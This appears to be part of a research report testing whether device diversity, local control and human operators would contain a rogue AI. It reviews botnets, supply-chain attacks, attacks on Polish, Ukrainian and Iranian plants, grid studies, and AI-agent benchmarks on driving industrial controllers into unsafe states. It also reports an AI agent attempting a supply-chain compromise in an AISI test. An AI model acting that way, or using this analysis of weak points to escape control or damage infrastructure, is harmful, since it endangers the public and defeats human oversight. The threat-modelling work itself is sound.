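On 2 November 2026, Google announced that it and its partners had cut the operators of the XCPE botnet off from a large number of TV boxes that were infected before anyone bought them. Google's *Shutting the Door on the XCPE Botnet* (2026) describes a backdoor, hidden code that lets an outsider in, on more than 1.3 million Android set-top boxes. Google has high confidence that the Chinese manufacturer Videostrong built the backdoor deliberately and ran the botnet for profit. Videostrong sold access to criminals, who used the boxes to commit advertising fraud, relay strangers' internet traffic and install more malware.

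The backdoor appeared in multiple brands because Videostrong also designs and builds products that other companies sell under their own names. *Google takes down XCPE botnet of 1.3M Android TV boxes* (2026) quotes a passage saying that Google found it in "many different device models and brands over multiple years". It can be hard to tell who makes a given box. TechSpot's *Cheap Android TV boxes came with malware* (2026) lists a Mecool model among Videostrong's own devices, but Krebs on Security reports that Skyworth Technology, a different Chinese company, sells the Mecool brand.

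XCPE also spread across product types, though only slightly. Zorz (2026) reports in *Google disrupts XCPE botnet, bans the company behind it* that nearly all the infected devices were TV boxes, but that Google also found the malware in telehealth devices, karaoke machines and digital signs. The operators could control a TV box remotely, seeing its screen and typing on it. None of these accounts describes anyone interfering with the medical functions of the telehealth devices.

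After a factory compromise, most of the owner's precautions, such as a good password or a well-configured router, don't help because the malware is already inside the home. Kimwolf's operators had to find a way into each TV box, whereas XCPE's boxes arrived already compromised. The main limit is that a factory can compromise only the devices it makes. Videostrong could not put a backdoor in another company's thermostat, and the malware Google found was for Android.

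Google also expects the operation to cut off at least 10 million more devices. Videostrong's criminal customers had infected those devices by other routes, so they are poor evidence of what one manufacturer can reach. The 1.3 million figure may be too low. Ben Brundage, the founder of Synthient, told Krebs on Security that it was "highly conservative".

BADBOX 2.0, an earlier botnet, is better evidence that factory malware can reach many kinds of product. The FBI's *Home Internet Connected Devices Facilitate Criminal Activity* (2025) lists TV boxes, projectors, digital picture frames and aftermarket car entertainment screens. Criminals had either infected these products before sale or hidden malware in apps required during set-up. Google's *We’re taking legal action against the BadBox 2.0 botnet* (2025) puts the number of infected devices at more than 10 million. A few months earlier, according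 to SecurityWeek, the security firm Human Security had estimated just over one million, in more than 220 countries and territories.

BADBOX 2.0 infected products from several Chinese manufacturers, and somebody added the backdoor at an unknown point in the supply chain, so the case does not show that a single supplier could reach all of them. The devices, which included projectors and car entertainment screens, were also less varied than their uses suggest. For this malware they were all cheap Android computers, because they ran the free, open-source version of Android without Google's certification.

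Certification probably protects people, but XCPE got through it. Google requires makers of certified Android devices to pass security tests, and Videostrong had found a gap in the tests. Google has since closed the gap, tightened its checks on firmware and banned Videostrong from making certified devices. This should help future buyers, but people who already own the boxes still have the malware, and Zorz warns that deleting the malicious app does not remove it.

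### A part that many products share

The flaws in Treck's and NicheStack's libraries were accidents, but somebody tried to plant one on purpose in xz Utils, a free set of compression tools that comes with nearly every version of Linux. A contributor using the name Jia Tan did useful work on the project for more than two years and eventually shared control of it with its original maintainer. In February and March 2024, Jia Tan released two versions containing a backdoor that would have let its creator into many Linux servers. Nobody has publicly established who Jia Tan was.

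Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer, discovered the backdoor while testing something else. He noticed that logging in to a machine took about half a second longer than it should, investigated, and published his findings on 29 March. By then the backdoor had reached test versions of Debian and Fedora, two popular kinds of Linux, and a few systems that take new software as soon as it comes out. It had not reached the standard releases that most servers run.

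The backdoor would have worked on different kinds of Linux, whereas an ordinary flaw in one of them might not affect the others. But it worked only on computers with the processors common in PCs and servers, and only if the Linux distributor had built its software in certain ways. Many routers and cameras have other processors, so it would not have affected them. Mirai's operators got around the same obstacle by making a version for each type of processor, so attackers can overcome this limit with extra work.

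Open-source projects depend on people to review proposed changes. That safeguard failed at xz Utils because the person making the changes had become one of the reviewers. In July 2026, an AI agent attempted a supply-chain compromise of a public project during a UK AI Security Institute (AISI) test with open internet access and some safety filters switched off. A human maintainer refused the agent's code. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) credits this narrow escape to human vigilance, not to a reliable technical barrier.

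Later that summer, a worm called ChainDrop compromised many packages at once on npm, a public library from which programmers download ready-made JavaScript code. Reports from the same day put the number of packages at 400 (Muncaster, 2026, *ChainDrop Worm Hits 400 npm Packages with Two Billion Monthly Installs*) and at over 1,300 (TechRadar, *New ChainDrop worm poisons over 1,300 npm packages*). The worm stole login details. The outbreak began with a single compromised account on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, according to Underhill (2026), in *GitHub Account Breach Fuels Shai-Hulud npm Supply Chain Attack*.

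The figure of two billion monthly installs measures how popular the packages normally are. It includes installations of clean versions, and one company's automated systems may install the same package thousands of times a month. The number of machines that received the malware could be far smaller, and it can't be determined from these counts.

JavaScript packages run on Windows, Mac and Linux computers, so a mix of operating systems gives little protection against a malicious package. Its reach is limited to the people and programs that use npm, mostly on programmers' own computers and the servers behind websites and apps. A pump controller or a cheap thermostat would rarely contain an npm package.

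Update delays also limit the reach of a tampered component. A device gets the new version only after its maker has put it into the firmware and the owner has installed that firmware. These delays leave many routers with old flaws, but a router with a five-year-old copy of xz Utils did not contain Jia Tan's backdoor. Because owners update at different times, even devices of the same brand can run different versions, and a survey of brands would miss this diversity.

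### Through the update channel

An update channel removes most of that delay. An intelligence service used one to get into the networks of companies and governments through Orion, network-monitoring software made by the Texan company SolarWinds. *SolarWinds Cyberattack Demands Significant Federal and Private-Sector Response (infographic)* (2021), from the US government's audit office, GAO, explains that Russia's Foreign Intelligence Service hid a backdoor in code that SolarWinds then unknowingly included in its updates. The company signed the updates as usual, so customers' computers accepted them as genuine.

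About 18,000 of SolarWinds' 300,000 customers downloaded a tampered version of its software, but the company thinks the intruders hacked fewer than 100 of them, according to The Record's *SolarWinds says fewer than 100 customers were impacted by supply chain attack*. SolarWinds had an interest in reporting a low number, but the US government's count was similar, at roughly 100 companies and nine federal agencies, according to SecurityWeek.

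So the intruders went further with only about one in every 180 customers who downloaded the backdoor. Local control worked as intended for some of the others, which either never installed the update or ran Orion on isolated networks where the backdoor could not contact its operators. But the intruders mostly seem to have held back by choice, because they wanted secrets from particular organisations and every extra victim made discovery more likely. An intruder who wanted to cause as much disruption as possible would have had no such reason to stop at 100.

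NotPetya was far more destructive. On 27 June 2017, intruders whom the US and British governments identify as Russian military used an update to M.E.Doc, a Ukrainian tax program, to release malware that made Windows computers unusable. The malware then spread by itself across company networks, from Ukrainian offices to the rest of the world. The White House estimated the damage at more than $10 billion.

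The tampered update could reach only M.E.Doc's customers, few of whom were outside Ukraine. Once inside a company, NotPetya could spread as a worm without M.E.Doc, but only to other Windows machines, and most offices had little else. A company with a real mix of operating systems would have kept some of its computers working.

After the NotPetya attack, the shipping company Maersk had to reinstall about 45,000 PCs and 4,000 servers. Its ships' computers were unaffected, but the attack hit systems at 17 of its 76 port terminals, and lorries queued at gates that could not process them. At Chernobyl, staff measured radiation with handheld instruments after the automatic monitoring system went down. NotPetya's creators caused physical disruption without operating any cranes, and people limited the effects where they could still do the work by hand.

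On 19 July 2024, CrowdStrike, an American security company, caused a similar disruption by accident. Its software watches for intruders on companies' computers and regularly receives new information about threats from CrowdStrike's servers. One of these updates contained an error that crashed Windows. According to CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024), the company withdrew the update 78 minutes after releasing it. Windows machines that were offline throughout that time were unaffected, as were Macs and Linux machines.

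Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) estimates that the file affected 8.5 million Windows devices, fewer than 1% of the total. That is an average of about 109,000 a minute, while Mirai took 20 hours to infect its first 64,500 devices. As in the earlier example of an update server, being rare did not protect CrowdStrike's customers, because each received the file directly.

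The damage was also out of proportion to the share of machines affected. TechTarget reported that the outage halted airline services and disrupted healthcare organisations and government agencies. Delta Air Lines alone cancelled about 7,000 flights. The insurer Parametrix estimated that the 500 largest American companies, excluding Microsoft, lost $5.4 billion. Microsoft attributes the wide effects to the fact that many CrowdStrike customers run critical services. Withdrawing the file did not fix machines that had already crashed, and staff had to repair many of them by hand.

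### Reach, use and damage

Reports of a supply-chain compromise usually lead with the largest available number, which is normally the number of machines or customers it reached. This can be a very poor guide to how many of them an intruder used, or to how much harm followed:

| Case | Reached | Used by an intruder | Main harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| XCPE | More than 1.3 million TV boxes | Many, but no exact count | Fraud and relayed traffic |
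| BADBOX 2.0 | More than 10 million devices | Many, but no exact count | Fraud and relayed traffic |
| xz Utils | Some test and fast-updating Linux systems | None known | Almost none |
| ChainDrop | 400 to 1,300 packages, unknown number of machines | Unknown | Stolen login details |
| SolarWinds | About 18,000 customers | About 100 | Espionage |
| NotPetya | At least tens of thousands of computers | Nearly all of those reached | More than $10 billion |
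| CrowdStrike | 8.5 million computers | None, since it was an accident | Billions of dollars and days of disruption |

BADBOX 2.0 reached more machines than CrowdStrike's faulty file but disrupted hospitals and airports less. Part of the difference comes from the intruders' aims, as with Kimwolf, and the rest from what the machines were used for. Losing a few thousand check-in computers could close several airports, whereas ten million picture frames could fail at once without closing any.

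The containment argument also relies on the small share of the world's devices that anyone has managed to hijack. The share was small in all of these cases, and XCPE's 1.3 million boxes were about 0.006% of the world's connected devices. Yet NotPetya and the CrowdStrike outage each did billions of dollars of damage while affecting similarly small shares. These cases offer no precedent for a rogue AI running most of the world's machines, but it would not need most of them to interrupt important services.

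None of these cases combined large reach with skilled operation of physical equipment. The most harmful were also the least controlled. NotPetya destroyed the systems it infected, and CrowdStrike's file only crashed the machines that received it. The SolarWinds intruders controlled their backdoor precisely, but they used it to read data from about 100 organisations.

### What kept the damage down

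Code signing gave very little protection in these cases because Videostrong controlled the firmware of its own boxes, Jia Tan was entitled to sign releases of xz Utils, and SolarWinds itself signed the intruders' code. Signing still forces an attacker to compromise the supplier, which is much harder than sending out a fake update, and the attacks it prevents rarely make the news. SolarWinds responded by getting a new signing certificate and, more usefully, adding a check on its finished software before release.

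Staged release, in which a company sends an update to a few machines first and to everyone else later, has a better record. The long testing period for new Linux software kept the xz backdoor out of most servers. CrowdStrike already released its main program in stages and let customers stay one or two versions behind, but it sent its threat information to everyone at once to keep up with attackers. The automatic check that should have caught the error had a bug. Afterwards the company promised to release threat information in stages too.

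Releasing updates in stages works best against failures that are easy to see. A trial on a thousand computers would have exposed CrowdStrike's faulty file within minutes. A trial of a few weeks would probably have missed the SolarWinds backdoor, which caused no obvious problems. Staged release also delays security fixes, leaving most machines without them during testing.

Discovery has depended heavily on luck. Freund found the xz backdoor because of a half-second delay that most people would have ignored. The security firm FireEye discovered the SolarWinds operation after noticing an intrusion into its own systems in November 2020, about eight months after the first tampered updates went out. Both discoveries took unusual skill, but nobody had arranged for the right person to be looking. Because both compromises were discovered, they can't show how often others go unnoticed.

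Differences between platforms set the clearest limits. XCPE was confined to Android, NotPetya and CrowdStrike's faulty file to Windows, and the xz backdoor to certain Linux systems. These limits support the case for device diversity and fit the earlier evidence that Windows and Linux share very few flaws. However, the protection came from differences between a handful of platforms rather than thousands of brands, so an airline gained none by having Windows computers from ten makers instead of one.

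Accidents may make this protection look stronger than it is. CrowdStrike's faulty file did not affect Macs or Linux machines because its engineers had written it for Windows. But the company also supplies software for Macs and Linux, so its customers on those systems still depended on the same supplier.

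## Does control of a device bring control of a physical process?

An intruder who can switch a pump on and off does not yet control a town's water. At the waterworks described earlier, the controller's program will stop the pump once the tank fills, even if an intruder has ordered it to keep running. To keep it running, the intruder would have to repeat the order or change the program.

Physical processes usually also have protective equipment that acts independently of the controller when conditions become dangerous. A float switch wired into a pump's power supply can stop the pump when the water gets too high, whatever command the controller sends. In substations, protection relays disconnect a line or a machine when the current is too strong. Some protective equipment is purely mechanical, so an intruder can't reprogram it. But many modern relays are small computers on the plant's network,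 so an intruder may be able to gain access to them too.

Much also depends on how the plant is built. Stopping one pump achieves nothing if a second starts automatically or another tank can feed the town, and an intruder who has never seen the plans may not know about either. Finally, staff can take over by hand if they have time.

How much time they have depends on what the process stores. If a tank is losing water, then

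time until empty = water in the tank / (outflow − inflow)

If the pumps stop when the tank holds 250 cubic metres and the town uses 50 an hour, the staff have five hours before the tank is empty. That is probably enough time to drive out and start a pump. The stored water is the buffering, K, in Ashby's law. Heating systems also give staff time to respond, because hot pipes and buildings take hours to cool. But electricity grids store little energy compared with what they carry, so supply has to match demand almost from second to second, and only automatic equipment can react quickly enough.

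### Thirty wind and solar farms

On 29 December 2025, during snowstorms and freezing weather, intruders attacked more than 30 wind and solar farms, a large heat plant and a manufacturing company in Poland. The *Energy Sector Incident Report* (2026) by CERT Polska, the country's computer emergency response team, compares the attacks to arson because their only purpose was destruction.

At the wind and solar farms, the intruders targeted the substations that connect each farm to the distribution network. They damaged the remote terminal units, computers that send measurements to the network's operator and carry out its instructions. The operator could no longer monitor or control the farms as intended, according to a US government alert quoted by CyberScoop, but the farms kept generating electricity.

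The variety of equipment in the substations did not protect it. SecurityWeek's *Default ICS Credentials Exploited in Destructive Attack on Polish Energy Facilities* names three makers whose products the intruders attacked: Hitachi Energy, Moxa and the Polish firm Mikronika. The products included both protection relays and the screens staff use to monitor the substations. Dragos, the security firm that Lee runs, reported that the sites eventually recovered their remote terminal units but some other devices were beyond repair.

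The Polish farms kept generating power partly because of local control and partly because of what the intruders chose to damage. A wind turbine can turn without the network operator's instructions, and Enercon's turbines also kept running after the attack on Viasat. But CERT Polska warned that the intruders had enough access to put generation at the farms at risk. That weakens the case as evidence that local control protects generation, and the published summaries don't show how much each cause contributed.

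CERT Polska also concluded that the Polish grid would have remained stable even if all the farms had stopped. Thirty farms supply a small part of a country's electricity, and other power stations can make up for them. Having many small generators instead of a few large ones helps in this way, but the conclusion covers only these farms at that time of year. It would not hold for an intruder who could stop a much larger share of a country's generation at once, as someone with control of a large inverter maker's cloud service perhaps could.

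### Two heat plants

The large heat plant supplies almost half a million customers. The intruders had been in its network for a long time, had stolen sensitive information about its operations, and had accounts that let them move freely through its systems. When they tried to destroy the data on its computers, security software recognised the malware and blocked it. The heat stayed on. (They used the same malware against the manufacturing company, which CERT Polska considers an opportunistic target with no connection to the others.)

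Ordinary security software stopped the attack on the plant and may have kept a Polish city heated in 2025. Device diversity played no visible part, and the staff never had to test whether they could run the plant without their computers. The software was the same general kind of product as CrowdStrike's, which accidentally halted thousands of businesses in 2024.

How close the plant came to failing is unclear. The Record's *Poland uncovers second heat plant cyberattack that went hidden for months* reports that a senior minister said the attacks had come "very close" to causing a blackout for almost 500,000 people. CERT Polska wrote more calmly that the intruders did not achieve the effect they intended. The intruders had enough access to justify the minister's alarm, but erasing a plant's computers does not necessarily put out its boilers, and the staff might have kept some heat flowing by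 hand.

Intruders got further at a smaller plant, which heats the homes of 50,000 people. CERT Polska's *Follow-Up Report of the December 2025 Energy Sector Incident* (2026) disclosed this attack in August, though it happened on the same day as the others. The intruders shut down a steam turbine and the plant's water treatment system, which interrupted the combined production of heat and electricity. They had therefore gone beyond access and commanded equipment central to the process.

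The intruders could not keep the heating system shut down. Staff began restoring the systems about two hours later, while the intruders were still active, according to The Record. The outage was short, and customers never lost their heating. A two-hour response would be far too slow for a disturbance on the electricity grid, but a heating system cools gradually, so a shutdown has to last longer before households notice.

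The staff restarted the turbine without knowing that they were under attack. The plant was undergoing routine maintenance over Christmas, and they thought a contractor had made a mistake. This misunderstanding would have mattered more if the intruders had been able to stop the turbine repeatedly, because the staff would have been looking for the wrong cause.

The attack nearly stayed out of the public record. The plant reported the shutdown only for information, and CERT Polska investigated because of the date. The investigation took more than three months and succeeded only because one router with older software had kept its records. Other plants have presumably had unexplained failures that nobody investigated so closely, so the small number of known attacks with physical effects is a minimum. CERT Polska now wants companies to report unexplained disruptions as well as confirmed attacks.

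### What the Polish sites shared

The wind and solar farms had equipment from several makers, but they all used the same kind of network gateway, a device that filters a site's traffic and lets staff connect remotely. Counting the brands of relay and terminal unit in the substations would have shown some diversity but missed the shared gateway, which was the layer that mattered most. Counting thermostat brands similarly misses a software library they share.

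At the smaller heat plant, the common element was a private mobile network. Energy companies use such networks to connect remote equipment without putting it on the public internet, and the industry had regarded them as secure. This one let any device on it communicate with any other, including devices owned by organisations with no other connection to the plant. CERT Polska surveyed other users and found this arrangement was common in Poland. It believes the same is true abroad, and now advises companies to trust a private mobile network no more than they trust the internet.

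The organisations were legally separate and separately managed, but their machines shared one network. That is a serious problem for the idea that scattered ownership contains an intruder. A heat plant's engineers could know everything about their own equipment without knowing whose devices could reach it.

Hitachi Energy blamed the damage to its products on "insufficient cyber-hygiene within the broader system environment". The company has an interest in blaming its customers, but its explanation fits the evidence from household devices, where owners' habits were often a more important shared weakness than code.

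Investigators disagreed at first about who was responsible. The security firm ESET suspected Sandworm, a group with ties to Russian military intelligence, and Dragos suspected a related group. CERT Polska saw a strong overlap with a different group that had been publicly known for spying, not destruction. In July 2026 the UK and the EU formally blamed Centre 16 of Russia's Federal Security Service, according to SC Media's *UK and EU attribute Poland power grid attack to Russia’s FSB* (2026). CERT Polska did not name a culprit for the attack on the smaller plant.

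If the attribution is right, a well-funded intelligence service gained wide access to Poland's energy sector in midwinter but stopped only one turbine, and only briefly. That is encouraging, though nobody outside the service knows how much more it could have done or wanted to do.

### One plant in a hundred thousand computers

Stuxnet, a worm discovered in 2010, did achieve a sustained effect. The United States and Israel reportedly created it to sabotage Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz, where thousands of fast-spinning machines called centrifuges separated the kind of uranium that reactors and bombs need. Stuxnet infected more than 100,000 computers worldwide, but on nearly all of them it did not affect any machinery, because it acted only on industrial control systems that matched the one at Natanz. There it interfered with the controllers and destroyed about 1,000 centrifuges.

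The contrast between the two numbers is probably the best illustration of how far access can be from a physical effect. Stuxnet's creators had to understand one plant in detail, and what they learned did not carry over to the other infected sites. Such differences between sites are a form of diversity that no survey of devices would measure. Two sites may use the same controllers with the same firmware, one to mix paint and the other to move luggage. An intruder could disable the controllers at both sites in the same way, but would have to learn about each process separately to steer it.

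Local control did not protect Natanz. Stuxnet got into the plant's control network even though the network had no internet connection. Operators were on site and could have intervened, but the worm hid what it was doing, so they believed the centrifuges were running normally. People can take over only when they have some reason to think that something is wrong, as they did at the smaller Polish plant, where a turbine was silent.

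Even this effect was limited. According to an opinion piece from the Cato Institute, an American think tank, Stuxnet damaged about 980 centrifuges, roughly a fifth of those at Natanz, and delayed Iran's nuclear programme by a matter of months. International inspectors reported that Iran increased the number of working centrifuges during the attack, and its monthly output of low-enriched uranium rose from 80 to 120 kilograms. The piece was arguing against another cyber campaign, and output might have risen faster without Stuxnet, so the increase does not prove that the attack failed. But the figures suggest that an operator with spare machines and a strong motive can withstand a lot of sabotage.

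In *Stuxnet and the Limits of Cyber Warfare* (2013), the political scientist Jon Lindsay argued that cyber weapons are complex to build and their results uncertain, so they slightly favour actors who are already strong, and defence is more feasible than people generally think. Many others took Stuxnet as proof that such weapons would help the weak against the strong. A rogue AI with great technical skill might count as strong in Lindsay's sense, but it would still face uncertainty about how a plant it had never operated would behave.

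### Switching the power back on by hand

On 23 December 2015, intruders cut off electricity to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine by attacking three regional distribution companies within 30 minutes of one another. This account comes from CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, whose *Cyber-Attack Against Ukrainian Critical Infrastructure* draws on interviews with staff at six Ukrainian organisations. The American team could not examine the technical evidence independently, but the interviews and documents broadly agreed.

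The intruders used the companies' remote controls to disconnect substations. The control logic didn't block the commands because disconnecting a line is a normal operation that staff carry out during repairs. Protective equipment didn't help either, because it makes lines safe by disconnecting them. Protection that works by moving a process to a safe state can't stop an intruder who wants the process in that state.

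People on site restored the electricity supply within hours. CCDCOE's *Power grid cyberattack in Ukraine (2015)* explains that operators had to intervene at the substations and switch the control centre from automatic to manual operation. The intruders had tried to slow the recovery by damaging computers and communication equipment. This damage affected the companies more than their customers, and the companies were still working under constraints two months later.

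The intruders also broke into the computers of three other organisations, half of those in CISA's account, without affecting their operations. The lack of disruption may reflect the intruders' priorities as much as any obstacle they met.

Manual operation worked because the companies still had manual switches and staff who knew how to use them. A power grid does not necessarily have either. A company that automates its substations may save money by keeping fewer field staff, and those who remain get less practice. Its plans may then still include manual control, but the first real test of those plans would be during an attack.

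### What an intruder has to know

Security specialists have described attacks on industrial systems as both easy and impossible. To assess these claims in *On the Significance of Process Comprehension for Conducting Targeted ICS Attacks*, Green, Krotofil and Abbasi (2017) used a testbed, a small working copy of an industrial system, and two practical examples to identify what an intruder would have to learn before deliberately manipulating a process without detection. They agree that the equipment often has weak security, but doubt that someone with few resources who relies on publicly available tools would know enough to manipulate a process undetected.

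A much older case fits their argument. In 2000 a man in Maroochy Shire, Queensland, spent months making the local sewerage system's pumps malfunction and silencing its alarms. Raw sewage spilled into the environment and killed marine life. His methods were simple compared with Stuxnet's, but he had worked for the contractor that built the control system and had taken some of its equipment and software with him, so he already had knowledge that an outsider would have had to acquire. He could also experiment and adjust as he went, while Stuxnet's creators had to build in their instructions beforehand.

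Needing to know how a plant works hinders outsiders much more than insiders, and an AI that helps run the plant may be more like an insider, such as a contractor. This requirement does little to stop an attacker who only wants to cause damage. The intruders in Poland, for example, could damage terminal units without knowing much about wind power.

Maschmeyer (2021), in *The Subversive Trilemma*, offers a more general explanation for why cyber operations often disappoint the people who order them. He argues that speed, intensity and control trade off against one another, so an operation that gains in one tends to lose in the others. His main evidence is the conflict between Russia and Ukraine. The supply-chain cases also fit fairly well, since NotPetya was fast and destructive but uncontrolled, and the SolarWinds operation was precise but slow.

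Healey (2022), in *Cyber Operations and Maschmeyer's "Subversion Trilemma"*, objected that this assessment "ignores several key factors". Another reason for caution is that a trade-off seen among human teams partly reflects the limits of those teams. Skilled people need a long time to learn how a plant works, and a service with few of them has to choose between working fast and working carefully. Whether AI reduces that time is a separate question. Even if skilled labour were unlimited, it would still be uncertain how an unfamiliar process would respond.

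### Could household appliances destabilise a grid?

In all these cases the intruders broke into the plants or companies that ran the process. Some researchers worry about an attack on the grid that wouldn't require breaking into a power company. Heaters, air conditioners and car chargers use a lot of electricity, and they are increasingly connected to the internet. If someone hijacked enough of them and switched them on or off at the same time, the sudden change in demand might disturb the grid.

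A grid's alternating current normally runs at 50 cycles per second in Europe and 60 in North America. When demand exceeds supply, the generators slow down and this frequency falls. It falls faster if the shortfall is large and more slowly if there is a lot of heavy spinning machinery on the grid. Power stations respond by raising their output. If that is not enough, automatic equipment disconnects some customers to keep the rest supplied (under-frequency load shedding). If that also fails, generators may disconnect to avoid damage, which makes the shortage worse, and the failure can spread.

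The dispute began with *BlackIoT* (Soltan, Mittal and Poor, 2018), which simulated five variations of an attack using hijacked appliances on models of real grids. It found that the appliances could cause local power cuts and, in the worst cases, large blackouts. An attacker could also use them to raise the cost of running the grid, to the benefit of a few electricity companies.

The main objection was that these simulations left out protections that grids already have. Grids have to survive the sudden loss of a power station or a major line, and the equipment that helps them do so also responds to a sudden change in demand, whatever the cause. In *Not Everything is Dark and Gloomy*, Huang, Cardenas and Baldick (2019) built a tool to model how failures spread and applied it to a large North American grid with more than 5,000 buses, the points where lines, generators and customers connect.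 They assumed the attacker already had full control of part of the demand. With the protections included, the simulated outcome was much milder than a general collapse.

The milder outcome is still harmful, because load shedding protects the grid by deliberately cutting power to some users. An attacker trying to black out a continent would have failed, but the protective equipment might itself have caused the local disruption that a less ambitious attacker wanted.

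Three years later, in *MaDIoT 2.0*, Shekari, Cardenas and Beyah (2022) summarise the earlier research as showing that existing protections prevent any large-scale harm, but argue that this depends on the attacker acting blindly. In their analysis, an attacker who knows more about the grid and its current condition could do more harm. Alvaro Cardenas co-wrote both papers, so the later one is better read as a limit on the earlier result than as a rival group's rebuttal.

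More recent studies have examined the protections. Forystek, Syrmakesis and colleagues (2025), in *Cyber-Physical Co-Simulation of Load Frequency Control under Load-Altering Attacks*, point out that load shedding and the system that adjusts power stations' output both rely on communication networks, and can fail if those networks do. They therefore built a simulator that models the grid and its communications together. *Load-Altering Attacks Against Power Grids* (2025) uses a model of Great Britain's grid that includes large batteries, a newer protection that the early papers could largely ignore. Batteries can respond to a fall in frequency faster than most power stations.

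*The Dark Side of Flexibility* (2025) notes that studies have seldom used realistic figures for how much demand an attacker could shift, which is a problem for both sides of the dispute. Both sides also rely on simulations. A simulated grid behaves as its builders expect, but real blackouts often involve something nobody expected, such as a relay with the wrong setting, so a real attack could do more or less damage than the simulations predict.

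Grid operators can prepare, at some cost. In *Protecting the Grid Against MAD Attacks*, Soltan and colleagues propose ways to choose generators' output in advance so that no line overloads after a sudden change in demand, or so that operators can clear an overload quickly. An American energy official quoted by Route Fifty (2019) considered attacks through household devices unlikely but thought they could become more likely.

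I think Huang and colleagues are more convincing about an ordinary botnet, whose operators know little about power systems. Their result is less reassuring about a rogue AI, which might well be the informed attacker that Shekari and colleagues describe. But even that attacker first needs control of the appliances, and all of these studies assume it already has it. The large botnets known so far consist mainly of cameras, routers and TV boxes, which use too little power for such an attack.

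Device diversity protects less in this case than it does inside a plant. Steering a heater precisely might take a different method for each model, but every heater can be switched on, just as every device on the internet can send traffic. Their combined demand affects the grid the same way whatever their brand. Diversity can therefore protect the grid only by making it harder to get into so many makes of heater, and a vendor cloud can remove much of that difficulty for the makes it serves.

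### Which protection did the work?

| Case | How far the intruders got | What limited the harm |
|---|---|---|
| Polish wind and solar farms | Damaged equipment and cut off remote control | Local control, and a grid that could have absorbed the loss |
| Large Polish heat plant | Wide access | Security software |
| Smaller Polish heat plant | Briefly stopped a turbine | People on site |
| Ukrainian power companies | Cut off about 225,000 customers for hours | People on site, with manual controls |
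| Natanz | Damaged centrifuges over a long period | Spare capacity at Natanz, and plant-specific design everywhere else |
| Hijacked appliances | Simulated only | Automatic grid protection, to a disputed extent |

Differences between brands of device do not appear in the last column, though they may have had effects that nobody recorded, such as deterring an intruder from attacking a site. Only the differences between whole plants clearly mattered, and they mattered only to an intruder who wanted a particular effect.

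People on site have the best record, but there are never many of them. The Ukrainian companies could send crews to their substations because the attack hit three regions rather than the whole country. If the same thing happened to every distribution company at once, each crew would have more substations to visit and no company could help another. Repairs that a company can finish in six hours might then take days, even if no site were more badly damaged. Scattered ownership could help if the owners have their own staff. But if they all hire the same contractor, as small operators of wind and solar farms may well do, they compete for the same few engineers.

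Staff also need instruments they can trust, which the operators at Natanz did not have. After the Ukrainian attack, CISA advised companies to practise running or shutting down a process safely, assuming that its control system "is actively working counter to the safe operation of the process". If the plant still has mechanical gauges, an operator who doubts the readings on the screen can check them against those.

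## Does AI lower the cost of handling each new kind of device?

Building Stuxnet required detailed study of a single plant. The containment argument depends on the assumption that each new kind of device also needs new work by experts, and that there are too few experts to cover thousands of kinds. If AI can do that work with few resources, device diversity offers less protection, even if devices stay as varied as they are now.

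Suppose that learning to operate one kind of device takes s days of study and w days of waiting, such as watching how a boiler responds on a cold night. The work for n kinds is then

work = n × (s + w)

Suppose an engineer wants one app to run many makes of heating system, and each make takes nine days of study and one day of waiting. If AI makes the study 18 times faster, each make takes a day and a half instead of ten days, so the engineer can cover about 6.7 times as many makes in the same time. The gain is smaller than 18 because the waiting takes as long as before and now accounts for two thirds of the total. But many copies of a model can study different makes at once, whereas an obscure device may have only a handful of human specialists.

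### Connecting to a robot dog

The clearest comparison of people with and without AI used a harmless task, getting an off-the-shelf robot dog to fetch a beach ball. In August 2025, the AI company Anthropic randomly divided eight of its researchers, none of them robotics experts, into two teams, only one of which could use Claude, Anthropic's AI model. Both teams had to make the robot fetch the ball first with the maker's controller, then with their own program, and finally without human steering.

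Anthropic's *Project Fetch* (2025) reports that the team with Claude took about half as long on the tasks that both teams finished. That team's largest advantage was in connecting to the robot and its sensors. There are several ways to connect to the robot, and some of the advice online is wrong. The team without Claude believed some of the wrong advice, gave up on the easiest method, and had still not connected by lunch. The organisers eventually gave them a hint. Once connected, they wrote their steering program faster than the team with Claude, although the program was harder to use.

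Anthropic's best model at the time could not do the tasks alone because it also got stuck connecting to the robot. *Project Fetch* (Ilie, Freeman and Troy, 2026) describes a second phase in which a newer model, Claude Opus 4.7, worked almost unaided. A researcher plugged a laptop into the robot, entered the first instructions and approved each command.

| Who did the work | Time for the four tasks that both human teams had finished |
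|---|---|
| Team without Claude | 361 minutes |
| Team with Claude | 181 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.7 alone | Under 10 minutes |

Opus 4.7 still couldn't fetch the ball. It moved the robot behind the ball and knocked the ball towards the start, but too clumsily to bring it back. People holding the controller could fetch the ball after some practice, because they saw it drift and corrected for it. Chin and colleagues treat this loop of sensing, deciding and intervening as the essence of control. Neither human team managed to write a program that fetched the ball, though a researcher with more robotics experience later succeeded.

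In less than a year, connecting to this robot went from taking a frustrating morning to taking a few minutes, while steering a rolling ball stayed difficult. These results cover one robot and eight volunteers, all employees of Anthropic, which makes Claude. The company acknowledges that the sample is small and that people less used to AI would probably have gained less from it. There was also plenty of information about the robot online, which isn't true of many industrial devices.

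### Four controllers, four processes

*PLCBench* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) tested whether an AI agent that can reach an unfamiliar industrial controller can go on to hold a physical process in an unsafe state, which is much closer to the containment argument. The study used commercial controllers from four makers, each with its own way of exchanging data, and paired each controller with four simulated processes: a single water tank, a heating process, a mixing process with both a level and a temperature, and a set of four linked tanks.

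Five models (GPT 5.5, Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.5 Flash, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Kimi K2.7) tried each of the 16 pairings three times, for a total of 240 runs. The controllers were real and ran real control programs, while a computer simulated the tanks and heaters. The agents had the controller's network address, a description of the process, a goal and access to some measurements. They had no information about how the controller communicated or which of its stored values mattered. A run succeeded only if the process stayed in the unsafe state for 30 seconds.

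| How far the agent got | Runs | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Never obtained a valid reading from the controller | 98 | 41% |
| Obtained a reading but changed nothing relevant | 5 | 2% |
| Changed something relevant but could not sustain the effect | 62 | 26% |
| Sustained the effect | 75 | 31% |

These stages roughly match access, command and sustained effect. Zhou and colleagues deliberately set up their controllers to accept changes, so an agent that could read from a controller could nearly always alter it too, and very few runs stopped between the first two stages.

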